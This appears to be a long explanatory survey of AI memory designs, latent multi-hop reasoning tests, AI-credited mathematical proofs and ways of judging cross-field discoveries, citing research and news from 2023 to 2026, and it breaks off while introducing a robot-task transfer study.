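M(new) = (1 − α) × M(old) + S(new)

An unexpected figure in a long report would produce a large gradient and so a large change in the memory. The term with η carries some of that surprise over to the words that follow, because they often explain the figure. The term with α makes the memory fade. All three settings vary with the input. Without forgetting, accuracy on a long-text test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

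Behrouz and colleagues tested models of up to 760 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards. In one test, the model had to find a single item hidden in 16,000 tokens, or word fragments, of irrelevant text. The best version of Titans found it 95% of the time, while three earlier designs that also compress their input scored zero. On BABILong, which requires reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents, a small Titans model beat both GPT-4 and a Llama model that was about 70 times its size and had a search tool. However, the Titans model had the advantage of extra training on the benchmark, which the larger models did not get.

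Google had released no code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version themselves for *Titans Revisited*, with less encouraging results. The memory usually helped. On film recommendations, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established method still did slightly better. They then froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly got worse. They suspect that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. Their version was small and didn't reproduce Google's best figures, so the results cast doubt on updating the memory alone but don't refute Titans.

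The follow-up, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), observes that an ordinary transformer has only two update speeds. Attention takes in every new word, and the feed-forward weights never change after training. The paper's design, Hope, adds speeds in between by passing information through a chain of feed-forward blocks, some of which update often and forget quickly while others update rarely and retain more. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it. Hope also includes a version of the Titans memory that also adjusts its own learning rule as it reads.

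In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, from material in their context. An ordinary model lost most of its gains when it studied the languages one after the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory, studying them the same way, did almost as well as the ordinary model did when it studied each language separately. On BABILong, after extra training, Hope maintained its performance up to ten million tokens, while Titans' performance dropped quickly after one million.

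Compression lowers accuracy in harder searches, though. In a search through 16,000 tokens with several similar items to tell apart, an ordinary transformer scored 61% and Hope 15%. A variant that kept ordinary attention and added the slower memories also scored 61%. The language experiment used this variant too. The new memories therefore look more like a supplement to attention than a replacement for it. Each memory begins a new text in a starting state set during training, so a system would have to save the changed memory to use it the next day.

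Others have since applied these designs in new areas. *Decision Titan* (2026) uses the Titans memory in reinforcement learning from recorded data, and *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-adjusting part of Hope to images. In *VisionHOPE*, the updates were unstable until the researchers limited the size of each step.

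## Testing whether a model connects facts it learned separately

To test whether a model can connect facts in its weights, researchers teach it two facts in separate documents, then ask a question that needs both. The model first has to answer immediately, then gets the same question again and may write out its reasoning before answering. Each fact needed for the answer is called a "hop", so a question that needs two facts is a two-hop question. The item that the two facts share is called the "bridge".

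### The basic test

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a controlled version in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They then fine-tuned four models on these facts, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of new text. For 450 of the chains, the new text also contained the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could practise combining facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, in many different wordings. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about those 243 chains, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

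Each part of this design rules out another explanation for the results. The names are invented because the web may already contain the answer to a question about real people. For example, a model might link the song *Imagine* to Yoko Ono without using the fact that she married its singer. The two facts never appear in the same document, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing together can learn to link them directly. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same document, the small open model Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions. The researchers also ask about each fact alone, since a model that never learned where Hay comes from would fail even if it could combine facts. These separate questions also give an upper limit on the expected score. A model that gets each fact right 90% of the time should get only about 81% of the pairs right, even if it combines them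 perfectly.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they couldn't. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct city about as low a probability as a city from another chain.

One possible cause was the order of a transformer's layers. If an early layer stores Hay's birthplace and a later one stores Russ's marriage, the model retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the city. But this problem should affect only about half of the chains. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into the higher ones, and the model still failed to connect them.

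### One fact in two directions

A year earlier, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had found that a model can fail to recall even a single fact when asked about it in reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one stating that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. After training on sentences like this, which put the description first, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For sentences that put the name first, it answered half of the questions correctly in the original order and none in reverse.

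The failure was milder with real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. GPT-4's training to protect privacy may explain some of this gap, but models without such training also showed a gap.

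Models easily reverse the sentence when it is in the context. People also find the alphabet harder to recite backwards than forwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which human recall fails so completely in one direction.

The reversal curse depends on how engineers train the model. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. When a sentence mentions the piece of music before Hawthorne, ordinary training rewards a model for predicting Hawthorne from the piece, but not for storing the link in the other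 direction.

### Clues that add up

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that models can sometimes connect scattered information during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and known cities such as Sydney. No statement named the city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. When the researchers asked for the city's real name, the model answered correctly (Paris, for example) without written reasoning 56% of the time. It could often pick out the local food too, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

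In other tasks, GPT-3.5 worked out a simple function such as x + 14 from individual input-output pairs, and the bias of a coin from individual tosses. GPT-4 did better on every task given to both models. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the same examples in its context than after training on thousands of them.

These successes are compatible with the failure on Russ and Showing. Every distance statement adjusts the model's internal numbers for the same name, City 50337, so the clues probably accumulate until those numbers resemble the ones for Paris. No statement about Russ moves the numbers for his name towards those for Showing. Performance also got worse as the structure got harder to name. In one task, the training data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, and GPT-3.5 identified the pair only slightly more often than the baseline.

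### What the bridge needs

Balesni and colleagues also tested pairs of facts in which only one was invented. They taught Llama 3 that a fictional Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on the model already knowing who created Scala. This time it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. It could answer only about 65% of the second-hop questions on their own, so its score was nearly a third of the highest possible.

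Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. The researchers then added combined facts about some of the people to the training text. Accuracy rose to as much as 76% for those people, even though they did not appear in the later practice questions. It stayed at 1 or 2% for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its training text included combined facts about that person.

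That seems too strong, since Nadia hadn't appeared in any combined facts either. The bridge probably explains the difference. In the biographies, the people left out of the combined facts had only friends who were also left out, so no training example had used those friends as a bridge. Scala, by contrast, appears in many kinds of sentences. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern: models combined facts reliably when the second hop resembled the training data and always failed when it didn't. In the failures, the lower layers found the bridge, but the upper layers had learned to turn it into an answer instead of using it for another lookup.

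In artificial settings, a small change to the training data can fix this. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added examples in which each bridge leads to itself, the equivalent of "Hay is Hay", and the model began to answer two-hop questions correctly.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) largely repairs the failure in ordinary language. A model fine-tuned on the news that a woman is now a citizen of Japan will say "Japan" when asked for her country, but it may still name her old country's head of state when asked for her country's leader. Shi found that fine-tuning mostly changes how the model selects words near the output. The model starts looking up the leader in the middle layers, where its representation of "the country she is a citizen of" still resembles that of her old country.

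Shi therefore adds a training penalty based on how far the model's internal state at the end of that phrase is from its state at the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The method needs no two-hop examples. On the half-invented questions from Balesni and colleagues, it raised Llama 3's score from 17% to 49%, with a ceiling of 67%. On 213 other questions, it raised Qwen2.5's score from 30% to 71%, above the 54% that model scored on the same chains with its original facts. So, at least in these models, the reasoning ability was already there, but ordinary fine-tuning had stored the facts in a form it couldn't use. The largest model had 14 billion weights and learned at most 20 facts at a time, so the results don't show whether the method would still work if new facts kept arriving.

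### Results from newer models

Most of what a model knows comes from its original training, not fine-tuning. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested whether models could combine facts learned this way in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One question asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning.

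| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt followed each question with the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but let the model do more computation before it answers. Without these added numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, and Greenblatt estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its scores.

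These tests also settled Leo Gao's January 2023 forecast that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao's harder test question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). With the extra numbers, Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 got it wrong on all 128 attempts.

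The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* puts the model's limit at roughly four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that looping, or running the same layers more than once, helps. A looped model that finds the bridge late gets another chance to look up the next fact. The training method that Zhang and colleagues propose reuses layers in a similar way.

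Open models are some way behind. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on chains of real facts, using only chains in which the model knew every fact. Without writing out their reasoning, the models combined two facts 37–64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion weights recalled single birth years at least 99% of the time. On a very simple version that required connecting two facts, only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most models scored close to chance.

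Models have also improved at tasks other than connecting chains of facts without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models and 43 sets of tasks, from mathematics to tool use. According to an abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, the length of task that the best models can complete without written reasoning, with a 50% success rate, has doubled roughly every year for six years. GPT-5.5 could do tasks that take a person just over three minutes.

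The early failures to connect separately learned facts therefore still occur when ordinary fine-tuning adds the facts, at least in small models. The best models can now connect two or three facts from their original training more often than not.

### Why written reasoning helps

When Greenblatt let Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, the model answered 96.8% of the questions correctly. It recalled the single facts 99.7% of the time, so a chain of four lookups should succeed about 98.8% of the time. Written reasoning therefore removed nearly all the difficulty of combining the facts.

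If the model doesn't write out the intermediate answer, "Hay", it has to use its internal state for that name as the cue for the next fact. Balesni and colleagues suspect the model fails at this step because training taught it to produce "Hay" as an answer but didn't teach it to use that state as a cue. Once the model writes "Hay", the name becomes ordinary input, as it was when the model learned where Hay comes from.

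Experiments with facts in the context support this account. Detkov and colleagues put a chain's facts in the prompt under invented names and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time, but with six facts the best model succeeded only 29% of the time. In another test, the prompt listed the links in a network of 50–60 points. The models almost always named a neighbour of a given point, but named a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Having the facts in the context is not enough if the model must take many steps in a single calculation. Written reasoning solves this too, because each calculation then needs only one step.

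Extra calculation accounts for only part of the gain from written reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%. Opus 4.5 does worse than Opus 4 when it has to answer immediately, but it scored 96.8% when it could write out its reasoning.

### Is it still association?

Someone might object that a model isn't really associating facts if it has to write "Tesla died at 86" before it can name radon, element 86. A simple program with a database could do the same two lookups in a row. On this view, real association would mean retrieving the second fact without first writing down the age.

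But people also need to bring both facts to mind. Hardly anyone could name the element without first thinking of the number 86. Redwood Research's human times allow for pencil, paper and a calculator, so a ban on written reasoning holds models to a stricter standard than people. If the aim is to test whether a system can combine what it knows, written reasoning should count. A test that forbids it mainly measures how the weights store facts and how much the model can do in one calculation.

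The objection still has some merit, because the wording of a two-hop question includes the steps needed to answer it. If nobody has noticed that two facts belong together, there is no such wording to follow. A model also can't find the connection by writing out every pair of facts it knows, since a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. It needs some way to pick out the pairs worth considering, and people rely heavily on associative recall for this. The hidden-city experiment comes closer to testing that ability, since no training statement hinted that the distances identified a real place, but the researchers did eventually ask the model which city it was.

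### How these tests mislead

Testing a model on real facts can make it look better at combining them than it is. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and so many pages mention both Johansson and the United States that a model could answer correctly without identifying the year as 1984. Yang and colleagues leave out questions whose first item and answer may have appeared together in training. Nobody can be sure of removing all such questions for commercial models, because their training text is secret.

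Invented facts avoid such leaks but can make a model look less capable than it is. If Balesni and colleagues had tested only fully invented chains of facts, they would have concluded that models can't combine separately learned facts without written reasoning.

A model may also guess. Greenblatt chose questions for which the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", because writers use that phrase almost as another name for Andrew Johnson and a model hardly has to look anything up. MQuAKE, a popular test of edited facts, is easier to pass without connecting facts. In 241 of the 300 cases Shi sampled, the answer was the word that the researchers had just taught the model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 81–89% of such questions right because it only had to repeat the new word. It got about 30% right when the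 new fact was the bridge.

Finally, the prompt often supplies the link. Greenblatt's prompts for Gemini began with 20 solved examples, and the question itself can show which facts to connect. Suppose a model has learned separately that Ana works at a shipyard and that the shipyard is in Gdańsk. A user who asks which city Ana works in has named the person to start from and the kind of answer to look for. But if the user says that a parcel is waiting in Gdańsk and asks how to get hold of it, the useful answer is that Ana could collect it. The request mentions neither her nor the shipyard, so the model would have to work back from Gdańsk to the shipyard and then to Ana. A model could answer the first question correctly every time and still never suggest Ana in response to the second.

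## Judging discoveries that connect distant fields

Scientists often have to recall a half-forgotten result without being told that it bears on their problem. Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that language models had memorised most of human knowledge but hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quotes him and recalls the economist Tyler Cowen's 2023 quip that perhaps the models had made such connections and nobody had asked. Cowen had since become less sure, and Patel said he had heard no good answers.

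### A process for having ideas

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed an answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), which argues that models can't learn from experience and don't think in the background. Their weights are frozen, and Gwern knows of no person with severe amnesia who produced a major new idea. Models also think only when prompted, whereas a person's mind keeps working, which is why a clever retort can arrive hours too late. Gwern suggests that the brain constantly retrieves random pairs of memories, considers each pair briefly and lets only the interesting results reach consciousness.

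Engineers could build something similar for a language model:

1. A program draws two items at random from a large store of text.
2. A model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as a problem they share.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program saves the best ideas in the store, where later draws can pair them with something else.

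The last step lets the loop build combinations of three or more facts while looking only at pairs. The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to have, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one.

The loop is expensive because almost every pair fails to yield a useful idea. Gwern roughly estimates that it could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, a "daydreaming tax" that few users would pay for an occasional insight. Drawing only on material close to the user's topic would be cheaper, but it might exclude the distant pairs that matter.

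The critic's errors could be a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose one pair in a million contains a real discovery, and the critic wrongly approves one worthless idea in a thousand. After a million pairs, the store would hold one discovery and about 1,000 mistakes, and later draws would build on those mistakes. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

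### Points in the plane and prime numbers

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance on the grid. A point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives each of these points 16 neighbours at distance 1. 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime, 17, gives 1,105 and doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But each new prime is larger than the last and needs a larger grid, so the number of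 pairs at distance 1 grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the number of pairs would fall below *n*^1.01, for example, once *n* was large enough.

Grid points correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 is not prime, because it splits into the factors 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*. OpenAI's model replaced this system with an infinite series of larger and larger ones from algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factorise in such extensions. Along the series, a fixed set of primes splits into more and more factors, which provide the extra neighbours without the need for ever larger primes. These systems have many dimensions, so the construction then projects their points onto the plane. The original proof didn't quantify the improvement over the grid, but the mathematician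 Will Sawin later showed that the construction gives at least *n*^1.014 pairs for infinitely many values of *n*.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* presents nine mathematicians' assessments of the proof. The proof used old tools, since number theorists had known from the 1960s that the kind of series of systems it relies on exists, and others had used such series to build codes and pack spheres. In *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

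Even the link to number theory wasn't entirely new. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail. Sawin explains that the idea looked unpromising because the natural method, applied to any one fixed system, gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters.

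The model's written reasoning shows it making the connection. It wrote that the best arrangements might be enormously complicated when described algebraically, then turned to number fields, the systems in question, with the words "Number fields deserve a closer look." According to Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, nobody intervened after giving the model the problem. It produced the proof in one attempt, though along the way it tried ideas from many parts of mathematics and spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. OpenAI chose the problem as part of a collection by Erdős that it was using to test the model.

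### How many hints would an expert need?

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*. The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible sequences of that length. For the unit-distance proof, Gowers imagines three hints:

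- Look for a counterexample.
- Generalise the best known construction.
- Use number systems of growing size, but keep the primes bounded.

The first hint, to try disproving the conjecture, was worth more than one bit even though it only chooses between two options, because most experts believed the conjecture and Gowers says it never occurred to him to try disproving it. An expert might need further hints to finish, but he guesses that the full list would still be fairly short. He thinks the 2010s proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a closely related problem would need a much longer list, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection to the problem.

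Melanie Matchett Wood goes further and believes that the experts who analysed the proof could have found a counterexample themselves in about the same time. But nobody had a reason to bring them together for a problem whose answer everyone thought they knew. On this view, the model's advantage was partly that it had knowledge of both fields and worked on a problem that looked hopeless. The connection is still real, since human discoveries also look easier once somebody has pointed out which two ideas to connect.

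### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution in which a vortex under a smooth outside force spirals inward and speeds up as it stretches.

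This took far more searching than the geometry problem. On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and it set an unreleased model on all the open ones. It assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. About 100 agents soon solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to start from. It also used another AI system, Codex, to collect useful findings from each group and pass them to the rest. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. Work on Navier–Stokes generated roughly 130 billion tokens, and Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

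The central technique came from people who already worked on these equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that contains a singularity. The outside force in their version was too irregular to meet the prize conditions, and the AI agents found a way to keep that force smooth. This result is more important than the geometry counterexample, but it is much weaker evidence of distant association because it extends a known method within the same field.

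### A code that nobody recognised

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games conjecture in 2002. It concerns problems like giving each town on a map one of a fixed number of colours, under rules that each link two towns, so that one town's colour determines the other's. The conjecture implies that, if P is not equal to NP (as nearly everyone assumes), then with enough colours no efficient method can always distinguish maps on which 99% of the rules can hold at once from maps on which at most 1% can.

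On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof, along with a version that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, gave her first impressions in messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction. A code here is a redundant way of writing information, so that a test can detect errors by reading only a small part of the encoded text. The new code is neither the "long code" nor the "short code", two of several that researchers in this area already used.

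The proof therefore scores higher than the geometry result on the novelty of its tools but lower on the distance between fields. Other researchers were also looking for better codes. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer and two students used a new code to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games conjecture, and posted their paper on September 14. OpenAI's model probably did not get the idea from that paper, because rumours of an AI proof had reached Minzer three days earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

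Moshkovitz also found the proof almost unreadable without AI help, and many of its citations irrelevant. That makes it hard to tell where the new code came from. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but this doesn't show which earlier ideas the model combined to find it.

### One success in eleven

The Unique Games proof was part of a much larger release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 manuscripts into 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. Huxiu reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 because of sign errors.

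Most results needed little searching. The average one took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Gwern's random pairs would succeed far less often, because mathematicians had already picked OpenAI's 4,000 problems from a vast number of pointless ones.

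The figures also partly address Wood's complaint that the unit-distance announcement didn't show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. A success rate of 9% on open research problems is far too high for luck. But we can't tell from it how many of the 372 results connect distant fields, and Aaronson wrote in October that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. The pace hasn't slowed since. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the computer-checkable proof runs to 17.4 million lines.

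These results count against part of Gwern's explanation. The unit-distance model had no background process, and it didn't have to learn from earlier attempts over weeks or months. It found a connection because somebody gave it a problem and enough time to try many ideas. The Navier–Stokes agents came closer to Gwern's loop, since they generated ideas, kept the useful ones and used them to generate more. But they too were answering a question people had set. Cowen's quip that nobody had asked looks better in hindsight, although the models of 2023 couldn't have answered.

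### Solving problems and finding them

By November 2026, Patel thought AI had done what he had once asked Amodei about. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that in "a wholly verifiable domain like mathematics", AI systems now connect ideas from different fields so well that they produce hundreds of important results. He credits their great persistence and superhuman ability to link neighbouring fields, and expects the same combination to speed up AI research.

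The philosopher Toby Ord had already set out the main objection in August, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. He accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask deep questions or found new fields. There are more possible one-line mathematical statements than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could settle each one in a microsecond would never get to the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians find good questions without generating most of the bad ones first, and nobody has shown that AI can do this.

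Ord also points out that the question "Is it true that *n* points never have many more than *n* unit distances?" contains everything in the eventual theorem except whether the answer is yes or no. Someone must still find the proof, but the question's author has already decided what is worth proving. Developing a new field takes even more, since people couldn't even state most of the questions probability theory answers before it existed. Ord thinks AI may soon learn to pose such questions and develop new fields, but he complains that researchers have no good tests of these abilities and no obvious way to reward them in training.

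Patel quotes Ord and replies that the ability to ask deep questions can't be essential for major results, because AI has solved a Millennium problem without it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Ord, who never said that solving problems required this ability.

They disagree less than they seem to, because two abilities are involved. Cross-task association requires the model to find the connection itself, but someone else may supply the problem. The unit-distance result qualifies, since OpenAI supplied the geometry problem and the model found the connection to number theory. But Patel's original example also requires noticing that there is a problem to solve, since nobody asks the person whether the two causes of a symptom point to a cure. The mathematical results provide almost no evidence about whether models can do that.

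### Four criteria for credit

The three proofs suggest what to check before crediting a discovery to association.

The first step is to check that the training data does not already contain the connection. Patel recalls that when AI began solving Erdős problems earlier in 2026, people suspected that similar solutions were already in the literature. The discovery can still use known tools, because association works with what one already knows.

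The fields should also be far apart, or the result may show only skill within one of them. No standard measure of distance exists, but one could be based on Gowers's idea. The fields are far apart if a hint naming the second field would surprise most experts on the problem.

Hints need more careful assessment than they usually get. OpenAI gave one group of agents a correct hint by telling it to prove that fluids can develop a singularity. But it gave other groups the opposite instruction, so covering both possibilities took extra searching. The rumour, by contrast, suggested that the problem was within reach, which helps when deciding where to spend several million dollars, even though it didn't reveal a method.

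Lastly, there should be an easy, reliable way to check whether a suggestion is correct. Without it, a model that makes thousands of suggestions will sometimes be right by luck, and people will remember the successes.

| | Unit distances | Navier–Stokes | Unique Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New result from old tools | New result from an extended method | New result and a new code |
| Distance between fields | Large | Small | Small |
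| Hints beyond the problem | None known | A rumour, and direction between stages | None known |
| Check | Mathematicians read it | Computer-checked | Computer-checked |

The unit-distance proof is the best evidence of the three for distant association, although it is the least difficult. A discovery's fame and difficulty are poor measures of how well it demonstrates distant association.

### The disputed enzyme

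In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models had found an unusual pattern in viral DNA that appeared to belong to an unknown enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as his team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports Anthropic's reply that it doesn't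 train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

The finding was new to the published literature, but researchers in Copenhagen may already have known about it. The dispute is over whether there were hints. The finding is also harder to check than a mathematical result. Anyone with the databases can confirm that the pattern exists, but only laboratory work can show what the enzymes do, and in early October nobody knew.

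The disputed points may not matter here. Even if Anthropic is right about all of them, the agents searched a huge amount of genetic data and recognised something similar to a known genetic system. That could be a valuable discovery, but it doesn't connect two distant fields and is closer to recognising Hall's aspidistra.

The Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models, among others, in their own work on closely related equations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether scientists can trust these tools with unpublished work. As more scientists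 discuss unfinished work with AI, it also gets harder to show that a model reached a result without a hint.

### Where checking is slow

Patel's original example was medical, and medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 new uses for existing drugs and ten of them work. If these were proofs, a computer might find the ten in a day, but doctors would need years of trials, and most of the ten would probably never get one. So a shortage of AI discoveries in medicine doesn't show that models can't make the connections, because the right ones may already be in a list that nobody can afford to test.

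Where solutions are easy to check, as in mathematics, developers also use the checks in training to reward a model automatically for each correct solution. A model may therefore have had far more practice at connecting ideas in mathematics than in medicine or history. In that case, its success in mathematics would make it look more capable in other fields than it is, and better laboratories alone wouldn't close the gap.

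The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between these two explanations. OpenAI says its unit-distance model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, which makes some carry-over to other fields more likely. Its claim that the ability to connect distant ideas should be useful in biology and medicine is still a prediction. Researchers could test this by taking a model whose training data stops at a certain date, having it rank possible links between drugs and diseases, and comparing its top choices with the results of trials that finished later. If the model beat specialists who had only the same information, slow checking would be the main obstacle to discoveries in medicine.

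## Measuring transfer from one task to another

Developers train models heavily on mathematics, so it matters whether that training also makes a model better at medicine or law. To find out, researchers compare the model with a copy trained without the extra mathematics.

Even then, a gain may have little to do with mathematics. Almost any further training can help, for instance by teaching a model to give its answer in the form the tester expects. A better experiment therefore adds a copy that trained on something unrelated, and compares the two gains:

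benefit of relatedness = (gain from the related task) − (gain from the unrelated task)

Each gain is the improvement over a copy with neither kind of training.

### A robot arm and twelve tasks

Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *EmbodiedEvo*, using a simulated robot that GPT-6 Astra controlled by writing programs. Astra first practised a task on a single arrangement of objects and saved what it learned in files. Some files held working procedures, such as a way to grip a ring by its rim, and others held lessons, such as waiting for a demonstration to finish before moving. The researchers then gave the files to a fresh copy of Astra, with the same weights, and had it work with new arrangements.

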